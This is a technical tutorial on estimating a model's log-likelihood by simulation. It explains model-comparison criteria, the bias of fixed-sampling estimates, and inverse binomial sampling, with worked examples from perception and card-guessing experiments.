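# Estimating a Model's Log-Likelihood by Sampling, and What Precision Costs

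## What a log-likelihood measures, and why some models cannot report theirs

The likelihood of a model is the probability it assigns to observed data. The log-likelihood is the natural logarithm of that probability, measured in nats. Psychologists, biologists, economists and physicists use log-likelihoods to fit a model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) and to judge which of several models best accounts for the data.

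Many models can produce data but have no formula for the probability of what they produce. For example, a program that imitates a person playing a board game will choose a move, but nobody can tell from the code how probable that move was. Researchers instead sample from the model many times and estimate the log-likelihood from the results. Whether the error in this estimate matters depends on how they use it.

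### From a product to a sum

Suppose a participant in an experiment answers three yes-or-no questions, and a model gives the answers she actually chose probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. If the model treats the answers as independent, the likelihood is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.36. The logarithms of the three probabilities are −0.105, −0.223 and −0.693. They add up to −1.022, which is the logarithm of 0.36. For N observations with probabilities p₁ to p_N, the same rule gives

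log L = log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_N.

The formula also holds when a participant's answers depend on earlier ones, as long as each p is the probability of an answer given everything that came before it (van Opheusden, Acerbi and Ma, 2020, *Unbiased and efficient log-likelihood estimation with inverse binomial sampling*). For measurements on a continuous scale, such as response times, a probability density replaces the probability. The log-likelihood can then be positive, and changing the units from seconds to milliseconds shifts it by the same amount for every model, so only differences between models are meaningful.

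One reason to work with logarithms is that likelihoods can become too small for a computer to represent. A model that guesses at random between two answers assigns 64 responses a likelihood of about 5 × 10⁻²⁰, which is a log-likelihood of −44.36. With 1,100 responses, a computer's standard arithmetic rounds the likelihood to zero but can still represent the log-likelihood, −762.

### What model comparison does with the number

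*Fitting, Evaluating, and Comparing Cognitive Architecture Models Using Likelihood* (Stocco, Mitsopoulos and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example in which participants guessed 64 times whether the number on a hidden card was above or below five. For one participant, a model that decides by recalling earlier outcomes reached a log-likelihood of −35.65 at its best parameter values, and a model that learns from reward reached −30.11. The gap of 5.54 nats means the reward-learning model assigned this participant's choices a probability about 255 times as high.

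Both models had two parameters, which makes the raw comparison fair. A model with more parameters can bend itself to the accidents of one data set, so most comparisons charge for them. With k for the number of parameters, n for the number of observations and log L for the highest log-likelihood that the model can reach, the two common criteria are

AIC = 2k − 2 log L

BIC = k log n − 2 log L,

and lower values are better. AIC stands for Akaike's information criterion and BIC for the Bayesian information criterion. The charge in AIC has a derivation behind it. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, explain that the maximised log-likelihood overstates how well a model will predict new data from the same source, and that in large samples the overstatement is about k nats. (The factor of −2 is there for historical reasons.) When n is less than about 40 times k, they recommend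 adding a further 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1). BIC charges more than AIC for each parameter once there are eight or more observations.

For another participant in the card task, adding a third parameter to the memory model raised its log-likelihood from −45.88 to −43.32. AIC fell from 95.76 to 92.64 and BIC from 100.07 to 99.12, and Stocco and colleagues conclude that the larger model is better even after the penalty for complexity. But the BIC difference is less than one point, so an error of half a nat in either log-likelihood would be enough to reverse the BIC ranking. Stocco and colleagues calculated their values from formulas, so the values had no sampling error.

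Held-out log-likelihood needs no penalty for extra parameters. The researcher fits the parameters on one part of the data and computes the log-likelihood of the rest. Because the held-out data played no part in the fitting, extra parameters bring no automatic advantage.

The marginal likelihood treats parameters differently again. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, stress that it comes from integrating over the parameters and not from maximising:

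p(data) = ∫ p(data | θ) π(θ) dθ,

where θ stands for the parameters and π(θ) is the prior, a distribution that expresses which values were plausible before the data arrived. A model that fits well only in a tiny corner of its parameter space therefore scores poorly. The logarithm of the marginal likelihood also equals the sum of the model's log-probabilities for each observation given the ones before it, so it measures how well the model would have predicted the data as they came in. The ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods is the Bayes factor. Half the difference in BIC is a rough approximation to its logarithm. Dax, Heimel and Louppe (2026), in *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning*, add the warning that a Bayes factor is valid only for the priors that went into it. A ratio of maximised likelihoods, like the 255 above, is not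 a Bayes factor in this sense, although Stocco and colleagues call it one.

Kass and Raftery proposed a verbal scale for Bayes factors, which looks like this in nats:

| Difference in log marginal likelihood | Bayes factor | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 3 | Not worth more than a bare mention |
| 1 to 3 | 3 to 20 | Positive |
| 3 to 5 | 20 to 150 | Strong |
| Above 5 | Above 150 | Very strong |

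Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb for AIC gives a similar threshold. They say a model whose AIC is more than 10 above the best has essentially no support, which corresponds to a log-likelihood gap of more than 5 nats if the models have the same number of parameters. Van Opheusden and colleagues report that researchers often regard differences above 5 to 10 nats as strong evidence. These thresholds are conventions, and the right one can depend on the stakes. Kass and Raftery, for example, cite an argument that forensic evidence alone should settle a criminal trial only if the odds are at least 1,000 to 1, or 6.9 nats.

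The thresholds do not grow with the data set. The difference between AIC values of 280,000 and 280,010, an example from Burnham and Anderson, may look trivial, but it counts exactly as much as a difference between 80 and 90. Log-likelihood estimates therefore have to be very precise. An AIC of 280,000 means a log-likelihood near −140,000, and an error of 5 nats, enough to change the AIC by 10, is less than 0.004 percent of that.

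### Why a likelihood can be out of reach

Cranmer, Brehmer and Louppe (2019), in *The frontier of simulation-based inference*, describe a simulator as a computer program that takes parameters θ, draws a series of random internal states z, and then produces data x. The internal states are latent variables: they shape the outcome, but nobody observes them. To get the likelihood, one has to add up every way in which the program could have arrived at the observed data:

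p(x | θ) = ∫ p(x, z | θ) dz.

Sometimes there are too many hidden paths to add up. *Latent Target Score Matching, with an application to Simulation-Based Inference* (2026) uses the example of a ball that drops through rows of nails and bounces left or right at each one. The bounces are the latent variables, and the bin where the ball lands is the observation. The probability of a bin is the sum of the probabilities of all the paths that end in it. Twenty rows allow about a million paths, and a hundred rows about 10³⁰. A program can add up the probabilities row by row without listing the paths, but only if each bounce depends on the ball's current position and not on the route it took to get there. Simulations of particle detectors can involve billions of latent variables, according to Cranmer and colleagues.

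When the latent variables are continuous, the sum becomes an integral that usually has no closed form. *Surrogate-Based Bayesian Inference* (2026) treats a noisy simulator as a program that is deterministic once z is fixed, so the only difficulty is averaging over z. A computer can evaluate the integral on a grid when there are one or two latent variables, but with twenty, a grid of ten points per variable has 10²⁰ points, which is too many to evaluate.

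Other simulators can only be run. *GenSBI* (2026) mentions programs that discard their intermediate states and programs whose execution path depends on the random seed. An output has a probability in principle, but the code contains no expression for calculating it.

The marginal likelihood can be intractable even for a model with a simple likelihood formula, because computing it also requires integrating over the parameters. Mathematically, this is the same problem as integrating over latent variables.

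### Output only, or latent variables too

How to estimate a missing likelihood depends on what the researcher can access in the model. Cranmer and colleagues note that some simulators give convenient access to their latent variables, while others are effectively black boxes.

When a model is a black box, a researcher can only compare its simulated responses with the observed one. Each draw, meaning one random run of the model, either reproduces the observed response (a hit) or doesn't. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that recording only hits and misses loses no relevant information, since the likelihood of a response is the probability p of a hit. If m out of M draws are hits, the natural estimate is p̂ = m/M. Its average over many repetitions is the true p, and its variance is p(1 − p)/M. A researcher can fix M in advance or continue until the first hit, as inverse binomial sampling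 does. Either way, the responses must be discrete, because a simulated response time will never exactly match an observed one. The simulator must also be able to produce a response for one particular trial, given the participant's history up to that point.

Some models let the researcher compute p(x | z, θ), the probability of the data given the latent variables. *Latent Target Score Matching* calls such simulators "gray-box". They are common. *Machine Learning* (2025), a review of the field, observes that the joint probability of data and latent variables is often easy to compute because it involves no integration. The researcher can then estimate the likelihood by averaging p(x | z, θ) over M draws of z. Each draw contributes a graded value rather than the zero or one that a black-box simulator gives.

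Averaging the probabilities can require far fewer draws than counting hits. If half of the latent values make the observed response 30 percent likely and the other half make it 10 percent likely, then p = 0.2. Counting hits has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 per draw. Averaging the probabilities has a variance of 0.01 per draw, so it reaches the same precision with a sixteenth of the draws. It also works for continuous data, because we can average the density at the observed value instead of counting hits.

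The advantage disappears when the latent variables fully determine the response, because every probability is then zero or one again. The estimate can also be poor when only a few latent values make the data at all probable. Kass and Raftery describe this problem for marginal likelihoods: if the data constrain the parameters much more tightly than the prior does, most draws from the prior contribute almost nothing to the average, and a few large values dominate it. Importance sampling can help by drawing more often from the values that make the data probable and reweighting the draws.

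Researchers can also avoid the likelihood by comparing a few summary statistics, such as means or counts, between the simulated and observed data and keeping the parameter values that make them close. Cranmer and colleagues caution that summarizing the data this way always discards some information about the parameters, which lowers statistical power.

### What the logarithm does to an unbiased estimate

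An estimator is a recipe that turns draws into a number. Its bias is the average of that number over repeated use, minus the true value. Its variance is the average squared distance of the number from its own mean, and the standard deviation is the square root of the variance. The root mean squared error, or RMSE, combines the two:

RMSE = √(bias² + variance).

Both estimates of p described above are unbiased, but their logarithms are biased low because the logarithm falls more steeply below any point than it rises above it. Suppose the true p is 0.2 and an estimator returns 0.1 half the time and 0.3 the other half. The estimates average 0.2, but their logarithms average −1.753, which is 0.144 nats below the logarithm of 0.2, −1.609. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a downward-bending curve's values is at most the curve's value at the average, so the mean of log p̂ is at most log p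 for any unbiased p̂.

A Taylor expansion gives the size of the shortfall. Write p̂ = p + e, where e is an error with mean zero. Then

log p̂ = log p + e/p − e²/(2p²) + smaller terms.

On averaging, the term in e disappears and e² becomes the variance of p̂, which leaves

bias of log p̂ ≈ −Var(p̂)/(2p²).

In the example, the variance is 0.01 and the formula gives −0.125, reasonably close to the exact −0.144. The term e/p also shows that the standard deviation of log p̂ is roughly that of p̂ divided by p. The bias is therefore about minus half the variance of log p̂.

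When p is estimated by the fraction of M draws that are hits, the variance of that fraction is p(1 − p)/M, and the bias of its logarithm is approximately −(1 − p)/(2pM). Doubling the draws halves this bias. The approximation is good only when pM, the expected number of hits, is well above one. With p = 0.01 and 100 draws, 37 percent of runs produce no hits, which makes the estimated log-likelihood minus infinity. Strictly, the raw estimator has infinite bias for every p below one, because a run without hits is always possible. With p = 0.2 and 100 draws, the chance of such a run is about 2 in 10 billion, which is small enough to ignore.

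Estimating the likelihood itself, rather than its logarithm, is useless in practice, as Van Opheusden and colleagues explain. If the estimates for separate observations are independent and unbiased, their product is also unbiased. But a single observation without a hit makes the whole product zero, so with enough observations the estimate is nearly always zero, and it is right on average only because of rare, enormous values.

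### How the errors grow with the data

The log-likelihood of a data set is a sum, and so is the error in its estimate. If each of N observations contributes the same bias b, the total bias is N × b. Independent random errors partly cancel. Their variances add, so a standard deviation of s per observation becomes √N × s in total. Take p = 0.2 for every observation and 100 draws each, which gives a bias of −0.02 nats and a standard deviation of 0.2 per observation:

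| Observations | Total bias | Total standard deviation | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 100 | −2.0 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 500 | −10.0 | 4.5 | 11.0 |
| 2,500 | −50.0 | 10.0 | 51.0 |

In a short experiment, noise is a larger problem than bias. But over 500 observations, a small bias of 0.02 nats per observation adds up to 10 nats, which is by itself as large as the gap that researchers treat as strong evidence.

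Van Opheusden and colleagues consider bias more dangerous than noise because averaging over participants reduces only noise, and an algorithm that searches for the best parameters can smooth over noise but cannot detect bias. They allow that a researcher may sometimes accept a little bias in return for less variance and fewer draws.

When two models are compared, the bias cancels only if both spread their probabilities in the same way. Suppose model A gives each of 800 responses a probability of 0.2, while model B gives half of them 0.4 and the other half 0.1. The true log-likelihoods are identical, because 0.4 × 0.1 equals 0.2 × 0.2. With 100 draws per response, the formula gives a bias of −16 nats for A and −21 for B, so A has a false lead of 5 nats. The noise in that gap is larger, about 8.6 nats. Averaging ten separate log estimates, each from 100 draws, reduces the noise to 2.7 nats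 but leaves the false lead at 5. Pooling the same 1,000 draws per response before taking the logarithm gives the same noise and reduces the false lead to half a nat.

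## A two-choice perception experiment with a fixed number of draws

Van Opheusden and colleagues tested sampling estimates on a simulated experiment whose likelihood has a known formula, so they could compare every estimate with the exact value. In each of 600 trials, a participant sees a tilted patch for a quarter of a second and reports whether it leans left or right of a vertical reference line. The tilt s varies across trials around 0° with a standard deviation of 3°, so only some patches are easy to judge.

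The simulated participant has three parameters. Because of sensory noise, she perceives a tilt x that differs from s by a normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. She answers "right" if x is above a threshold μ, which is zero for an unbiased participant. On a fraction γ of trials, the lapse rate, she ignores the patch and guesses. These rules give

P(right | s) = γ/2 + (1 − γ) Φ((s − μ)/σ),

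where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For example, with σ = 2°, μ = 0.1° and γ = 0.1, a patch that leans 3° to the right gets the answer "right" with probability 0.88 and "left" with probability 0.12.

### Each trial as a coin

Now suppose the researcher doesn't have the formula and can only run the simulated participant. A real participant answered "left" to the patch above. If the researcher shows the same patch to the simulated participant many times, about 12 percent of its answers will also be "left". Each run is a hit if it matches the real answer and a miss otherwise, like the toss of a coin with an unknown hit probability p. Each trial has its own p, because p depends on both the patch and the real participant's answer.

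Fixed sampling means tossing each coin M times, with M chosen in advance, and turning the number of hits m into an estimate of log p. Two simple estimators are

log(m/M)

log((m + 1)/(M + 1)).

The first is minus infinity whenever m = 0. The second is always finite, and van Opheusden and colleagues use it in their main analysis. With 100 draws it cannot fall below −log 101, or −4.6 nats, however improbable the answer is.

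Adding one to both counts also changes the sign of the bias. When pM is large, the bias of log(m/M) is about −(1 − p)/(2Mp). Adding one to both counts raises the fraction's average from p to p + (1 − p)/(M + 1), which raises the logarithm by about (1 − p)/(Mp). That is twice the size of the original bias, so the second estimator has a bias of about +(1 − p)/(2Mp).

The variance of either estimator is about (1 − p)/(Mp). Mohri, Schneider and Zhong (2026) derive the same bias and variance in *Generalized Distributional Alignment Games for Unbiased Answer-Level Fine-Tuning*, but for training language models on the logarithm of how often an answer appears in a small batch.

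With 500 trials, p = 0.1 and M = 100, the bias per trial is 0.9/20 = 0.045 nats. This adds up to about 22 nats, downward for the first estimator and upward for the second. The standard deviation is 0.3 nats per trial and 0.3 × √500 = 6.7 nats in total, so the total bias is more than three times the standard deviation, even after 50,000 runs of the model. The first estimator also gives a total of minus infinity in about 1.3 percent of repetitions, because at least one of the 500 trials has no hits.

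### The expected number of hits

When M is large and p is small, the bias depends on their product alone. Van Opheusden and colleagues write λ for pM, the expected number of hits, and show that the bias of the second estimator approaches

e^(−λ) Σ (λ^m/m!) log(m + 1) − log λ,

where the sum runs over m = 0, 1, 2 and so on. The formula comes from replacing the binomial distribution of m with a Poisson distribution, its limit for rare events.

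The two estimators have opposite biases, so a constant between 0 and 1 should do better than either. A constant of 1/2 cancels the leading term of the bias. *Location-adjusted Wald statistics for scalar parameters* (2017) describes a closely related correction for log-odds, which adds 1/2 to the number of hits and 1/2 to the number of misses and goes back to Haldane (1955) and Anscombe (1956). The table gives the bias in nats for log((m + 1)/(M + 1)) and log((m + 1/2)/(M + 1/2)).

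| Expected hits, pM | Bias when adding one | Bias when adding a half |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.37 | 1.72 |
| 0.5 | 1.01 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.28 | 0.03 |
| 5 | 0.10 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.05 | 0.00 |

With five or more expected hits, adding a half removes nearly all the bias. In the example with p = 0.1, it would reduce the 22 nats to less than one. But neither constant helps much when the expected number of hits is well below one. Most sets of draws then contain no hits, and those sets give the same estimate whether p is one in a thousand or one in a million.

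Van Opheusden and colleagues compare this to losing 100 bets in a row on a slot machine. The player can conclude that the chance of winning is probably below a few percent, but can't tell whether it is 0.1 percent or 0.01 percent. The difference hardly matters to someone deciding whether to keep playing, but it changes the logarithm by 2.3 nats. They also calculate the Fisher information, which measures how precisely data can determine a parameter. For log p it is approximately pM, so it approaches zero as p does, and the estimate then depends on the constant the researcher added.

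Van Opheusden and colleagues call the bias small once M is about 1/p. That seems generous, since their formula gives a bias of 0.57 nats at that point, which would add up to almost 6 nats over ten such trials.

### Why no formula removes the bias

Any estimator based on M draws assigns some number c₀ to the outcome of no hits, c₁ to one hit, and so on up to c_M. Its average is

Σ c_m × (M choose m) × p^m × (1 − p)^(M−m),

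with m running from 0 to M. Whatever the numbers are, this is a polynomial in p of degree at most M. The logarithm is not a polynomial. As p approaches zero, log p goes to minus infinity while the polynomial approaches c₀, so the two cannot agree for every p.

*V-ECE* (2026), which credits the result to Halmos (1946), gives a short proof that M coin tosses allow unbiased estimates of exactly the polynomials in p of degree at most M. Two draws are enough for p², for example, if we score one when both are hits and zero otherwise. No fixed number of draws is enough for log p, because it isn't a polynomial. Using the order of the hits or adding randomness doesn't help, because the order carries no information about p once the number of hits is known, and extra randomness only averages polynomials together.

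Frongillo, Kimpara and Waggoner (2022), in *Proper Losses for Discrete Generative Models*, find the same limit when trying to score a generative model by its cross-entropy using only draws from the model. Cross-entropy is minus the average log-probability that the model assigns to real data. They prove that no score based on a fixed, finite number of draws equals the cross-entropy on average. They also construct one that does when the number of draws is random, so the obstacle is fixing M in advance rather than lacking a likelihood formula.

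A researcher who accepts some bias might try to subtract most of it. The obvious way is to estimate p as m/M and add (1 − m/M)/(2m) to log(m/M). Mohri and colleagues show that this reduces the bias from order 1/M to order 1/M² for any fixed p. But the correction fails when p is close to 1/M, because the number of hits, m, then varies by about as much as its average and the Taylor expansion behind the correction no longer holds. Choosing a special value for the case of no hits doesn't fix this problem.

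Mohri and colleagues instead use a computer to choose all M + 1 values c₀ to c_M together, minimising the largest value of p times the bias. This worst case shrinks as 1/M², and they prove that no estimator can do better. Weighting the bias by p suits their application, where answers with low probability come up rarely, but it suits model comparison less well. If a model is correct, responses with probability p occur in a fraction p of trials, but a wrong model may give a tiny probability to responses that participants make often.

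### Why multiplying the probabilities fails

Multiplying the unbiased estimates m/M across trials would avoid the logarithm, but the product is right on average only because of rare values far larger than the rest.

In the example with 500 trials and p = 0.1, the logarithm of the product is typically 22 nats too low, which makes the product about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ times the true likelihood. The product is correct on average only because of rare runs in which its logarithm is about 22 nats too high. These runs lie 6.7 standard deviations above a typical run and happen about once in 100 billion attempts, so in practice no researcher will see one.

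The problem is worse when responses are rare. For a trial with p = 0.005, 61 percent of sets of 100 draws contain no hits, and one such set makes the entire product zero. With ten such trials, the product is above zero in only about one in 11,000 runs. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that the products would approach a log-normal distribution only if the factors were almost never zero. Sums of finite log estimates behave much better because they are close to normally distributed over a few hundred trials.

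### Choosing M when p varies

The simplest remedy is to make M much larger than 1/p on every trial, but the researcher doesn't yet know p and is trying to estimate it. A lapse rate sets a lower limit on p, because a participant who guesses on a fraction γ of trials gives each answer with probability at least γ/2. If the lapse rate is 1 percent, p is never below 0.005.

Even so, the least probable response determines M for the whole data set. Van Opheusden and colleagues describe an experiment with about 500 trials and a lapse rate of 1 percent. The model gives correct answers a probability of at least 0.5, but the participant will probably also make a few gross errors with p = 0.005, such as answering "left" to a patch that clearly leans right. Reducing the bias on a gross error to 0.05 nats takes about 2,000 draws, while a trial with p = 0.5 needs about 10. Using 2,000 draws for every trial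 would require a million runs of the model to estimate a single log-likelihood.

Too few draws can distort a comparison between models, because the bias is largest for the model that gives the errors the lowest probability. If a rival model has a lapse rate of 10 percent, it gives the same gross error a probability of 0.05, and the true difference in log-likelihood on that trial is log 10, or 2.3 nats, in the rival's favour. With M = 100, the second estimator is biased upward by about 1.0 nats for the first model and 0.1 for the rival, so the estimated difference is only 1.4 nats on average.

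Over a whole experiment, this can reverse the result. Suppose a participant makes 12 errors on 500 patches tilted so far that only a lapse can cause an error, which is about what a lapse rate of 5 percent would produce. The exact log-likelihoods are −66.0 for the 1 percent model and −61.0 for the 10 percent model, so the 10 percent model leads by 5 nats. With 100 draws per trial, the bias adds 12.0 nats to the first model and 1.3 to the second, and on average the 1 percent model appears to lead by 5.6 nats. The noise in this difference is only about 2 nats, so nearly every repetition would favour the wrong model. Adding a half instead of one would produce roughly a tie.

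Letting M differ between trials is more efficient. One can first estimate each p roughly, then give more draws to the trials that need them. Van Opheusden and colleagues say they arrived at inverse binomial sampling by thinking about such a scheme.

### What fixed sampling did to the fitted parameters

Researchers usually search for the parameter setting that maximises the log-likelihood, and a bias that was the same at every setting would not affect that search. To measure how much the actual bias affects it, van Opheusden and colleagues chose 120 parameter settings and simulated 100 data sets from each. They tried to recover the parameters with 1 to 100 draws per trial, using a search algorithm designed for noisy functions and starting from eight different points for each data set. As a benchmark, they also fitted the model with the exact formula. Those fits had some error too, because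 600 trials are not enough to determine the parameters perfectly.

The number of draws that fixed sampling needed was very different for the three parameters:

| Parameter | Result with fixed sampling |
|---|---|
| Response bias μ | As accurate as the exact formula with one draw per trial |
| Sensory noise σ | Strongly biased with fewer than 20 draws per trial |
| Lapse rate γ | Still not accurate with 100 draws per trial in the detailed test |

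The detailed test of the lapse rate used data sets with σ = 2°, μ = 0.1° and γ = 0.1. Averaged over a range of true lapse rates, the estimates became approximately unbiased at about 100 draws per trial. With 600 trials, each log-likelihood then takes 60,000 runs of the model, and a search may need hundreds of log-likelihoods.

The case of one draw per trial shows why the response bias is so much easier to estimate. With M = 1, the second estimator gives 0 for a hit and log(1/2), or −0.69, for a miss. Its average is −0.69 × (1 − p), a straight line in p. The sum over trials is therefore highest when the model matches as many responses as possible, which it does by always giving the more common answer at each tilt. This drives both the sensory noise and the lapse rate towards zero. But "right" still becomes the more common answer at a tilt of μ, so the search can find the correct bias even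 though it gets the noise and lapse rate wrong.

With more draws, the average follows the logarithm more closely, but the curve remains too shallow near p = 0. With 100 draws, the penalty for an error that has zero probability under the model is at most 4.6 nats, whereas the true penalty has no limit. The lapse rate accounts for such errors, which helps explain why it needs the most draws.

These results do not depend much on how the estimator treats trials without hits. When van Opheusden and colleagues used log(m/M) and replaced m = 0 with m = 1/2, the errors were nearly the same. Replacing m = 0 with m = 0.001 made the errors worse. They did not test adding 1/2 to every count, which should have less bias on trials with several expected hits.

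Model comparison depends mostly on how well each fitted model explains the data. Van Opheusden and colleagues therefore calculated the exact log-likelihood of the parameters found by each method, which leaves out any error in the final estimate. Even with many draws, the parameters from fixed sampling were much more than 1 nat below the best achievable value, while those from inverse binomial sampling were within 1 to 2 nats after only a few repeats. A researcher who used fixed sampling would be comparing poorly fitted models, and re-estimating the final log-likelihoods more precisely would not correct that.

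## Drawing until the model reproduces the response

Inverse binomial sampling (IBS) lets the number of draws depend on the trial. For each observed response, the researcher runs the model until it produces the same response, and counts the draws. If the first hit comes at draw K, the estimate of log p is

−(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(K − 1)),

or zero when K = 1. A hit on the fourth draw, for example, gives −(1 + 1/2 + 1/3) = −1.83 nats. The sum of these estimates over all trials is the estimated log-likelihood of the data set.

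Estimating p as 1/K and taking the logarithm, which gives −1.39 for K = 4, overestimates log p on average, by 0.19 nats when p = 0.5 and by almost 0.58 nats when p is very small.

### Why the estimate has no bias

The term 1/k enters the sum only if the first k draws all miss, which happens with probability (1 − p)^k. The average of the estimate is therefore

−[(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/2 + (1 − p)³/3 + …].

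This is the Taylor series of log p around p = 1, and it converges to log p for every p above zero. With p = 0.5, the first three terms are 0.5, 0.125 and 0.042, and the whole series adds up to 0.693, which is −log 0.5.

With a fixed number of draws, the average of any estimate is a polynomial in p, which cannot equal log p. If the number of draws has no upper limit, the average can be an infinite series and so can equal log p. Weights other than 1/k would give the series for a different function, so, as Van Opheusden and colleagues point out, IBS is the only unbiased estimate of log p when drawing stops at the first hit.

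The stopping rule is much older than its use with simulators. In *A Labour-saving Method of Sampling* (1945), Haldane considered a person who counts 1,000 blood corpuscles to find out how common one type is. The result might be 20 ± 1.3 percent, which is needlessly precise for many purposes, or 1 ± 0.31 percent, which does not differ significantly from 2 percent. Nobody can choose a sensible sample size in advance without a rough idea of the frequency. To solve this problem, Haldane proposed in *On a method of estimating frequencies* (1945) to count until m corpuscles of the type have turned up. If that takes n corpuscles in total, (m − 1)/(n − 1) is an unbiased estimate of the frequency.

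In 1959, Morris de Groot worked out which other functions of p have unbiased estimates under this rule. They are the functions with a Taylor series in 1 − p that converges for every p above zero, including the logarithm. Duncan proposed the method for econometric models in 2004. According to van Opheusden and colleagues, Duncan did not test how good the estimates were, and they know of no one else who adopted the method before they did.

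### How noisy it is and what it costs

The variance of the estimate for one trial is

(1 − p) + (1 − p)²/4 + (1 − p)³/9 + …,

a function called the dilogarithm and written Li₂(1 − p). It rises as p falls but never exceeds π²/6, or 1.64, so the standard deviation for one trial is at most 1.28 nats. The reason for the ceiling is that K is typically some multiple of 1/p, and for small p this multiple varies in the same way however small p is. The logarithm turns the multiple into an added error of constant size.

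The researcher doesn't know p, but K alone is enough to estimate the variance:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/(K − 1)².

For K = 4 this is 1.36. The proof above also works with 1/k² in place of 1/k, so the average of this quantity is exactly Li₂(1 − p). Van Opheusden and colleagues derive the same formula using a Bayesian argument. They start from a prior for p that Haldane proposed in 1932, and find that the IBS estimate and this variance are the posterior mean and variance of log p given K.

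The variance estimate is crude for a single trial, since a hit on the first draw makes it zero, but it works well over a whole experiment. Van Opheusden and colleagues ran IBS on simulated data sets from the orientation task and divided each error in the total log-likelihood by its estimated standard deviation. These ratios closely followed a standard normal distribution.

A response with probability p under the model takes 1/p draws on average to reproduce, so IBS usually needs one or two draws for responses that the model predicts well and hundreds for those to which it assigns very low probability. If the model is correct, a response with probability p also occurs in a fraction p of trials, so each response option adds exactly one draw (p × 1/p) to the average per trial. A two-choice task should therefore take about two draws per trial. Van Opheusden and colleagues report 2.22 for the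 orientation task, which is plausible for a parameter search that also tries values that fit less well.

In the earlier example, each of 500 responses has p = 0.1. One repeat, meaning one complete run of IBS over the data, uses about 10 draws per trial and gives an estimate with a standard deviation of 1.14 nats per trial, or 25 nats in total. Averaging R independent repeats divides the variance by R, so ten repeats reduce the standard deviation of the total to 8.1 nats. Ten repeats use about 100 draws per trial, the same as in the fixed-sampling example, but the IBS estimate is unbiased, whereas adding one to both counts in that example made the total about 22 nats too high.

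IBS is noisier than fixed sampling, which has a standard deviation of 6.7 nats in this example. When a trial has many expected hits, IBS needs Li₂(1 − p)/(1 − p) times as many draws as fixed sampling to reach the same variance. This ratio is 1.16 at p = 0.5, 1.44 at p = 0.1 and up to 1.64 as p approaches zero. Van Opheusden and colleagues acknowledge that fixed sampling offers a slightly better trade-off for a researcher who can take enough draws to make the bias negligible.

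A researcher can store the current average, its variance and the number of repeats, then add more repeats later if a parameter setting turns out to be promising. But high precision takes many repeats. Reducing the standard deviation to 1 nat in the example would take 650, or more than three million runs of the model.

### Waiting for more than one hit

Much of the extra noise comes from averaging separate repeats, and a different formula avoids it. Mendo (2024), in *Estimating odds and log odds with guaranteed accuracy*, studies runs that continue until the r-th hit. If that takes T draws, the estimate

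−(1/r + 1/(r + 1) + … + 1/(T − 1))

is an unbiased estimate of log p. With r = 1 it is the IBS estimate. For r of two or more, its variance is below 1/(r − 1) whatever p is.

Ten repeats of IBS on the same trial are also one long run to the tenth hit, so a researcher can apply Mendo's formula to the total number of draws instead of averaging ten estimates. Suppose two repeats take five draws in total. The average of the two IBS estimates is −0.92 if the repeats took one and four draws, but −1.25 if they took two and three. This difference is noise, because how the draws split between the repeats gives no further information about p. Mendo's formula gives −(1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = −1.08 in both cases.

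For the example with 500 trials, p = 0.1 and about 100 draws per trial, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Bias (nats) | Standard deviation (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed sampling, adding one | +22 | about 6.7 |
| Fixed sampling, adding a half | less than 1 | about 6.7 |
| IBS, average of ten repeats | 0 | 8.1 |
| One run to the tenth hit | 0 | at most 7.1 |

Mendo's main subject is the log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), which statisticians use in logistic regression. A run that stops after r hits gives too little information about 1 − p when misses are rare. Mendo therefore makes a separate run that stops after r misses, and subtracts the estimate of log(1 − p) from that of log p. The difference is an unbiased estimate of the log odds, and its variance is below 1/(r − 5/4) for every p between zero and one.

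This lets a researcher choose the accuracy before knowing anything about p. With r = 27, the root mean squared error is below 0.2 nats. The expected number of draws is r/(p(1 − p)), which is 108 for p = 0.5 and about 2,700 for p = 0.01. No fixed number of draws can give this guarantee. Mendo also bounds the method's efficiency, the ratio of the theoretical lower limit on variance for a given average number of draws to the method's actual variance. The efficiency is above (r − 5/4)/r, or 95 percent for r = 27.

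### Dividing repeats among trials

So far every trial has had the same number of repeats. Some trials deserve more than others, because a repeat costs 1/p draws and the variance it helps to reduce is Li₂(1 − p). If trial i gets R_i repeats, the total variance is the sum of Li₂(1 − p_i)/R_i and the expected cost is the sum of R_i/p_i. Van Opheusden and colleagues minimise the variance for a given cost and find that R_i should be proportional to

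√(p_i Li₂(1 − p_i)).

This is largest when p is a little below one half. Near p = 1 there is hardly any variance to remove, and near p = 0 each repeat takes too many draws. A trial with p = 0.5 should get about four times as many repeats as one with p = 0.01, but the trial with p = 0.01 still receives more draws in total because each of its repeats takes so many more.

Van Opheusden and colleagues calculated that, for 500 trials with probabilities spread evenly between zero and one, the best allocation raises precision, the inverse of the variance, by a median factor of 1.584. Rounding each R_i up to a whole number, which also gives every trial at least one repeat, reduces the factor to 1.567. Elsewhere they mention a 2- to 20-fold reduction in variance, far more than this calculation shows for a typical data set.

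The gain depends on the data and can be small. In Section 2's example, 12 of the 500 trials are gross errors. Under the model with a 1 percent lapse rate, these errors account for most of the draws and most of the variance, so moving repeats between trials improves precision by less than 1 percent.

The formula also requires the probabilities, which are unknown. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest running about 100 repeats at one reasonable parameter setting, using the results to calculate the allocation, and keeping it for the rest of the search. This works if the same trials remain improbable when the parameters change. They expect this to usually be true, since a lapse is hard to predict at any setting. A poor allocation wastes draws but doesn't bias the estimate.

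### Very unlikely responses

If the model can never produce the observed response, IBS never stops. An improbable response can also take too long, because the expected number of draws grows exponentially as log p falls. A response with a log-probability of −10 nats takes about 22,000 draws on average. A parameter search therefore spends most of its time on the settings that fit worst, where precision matters least.

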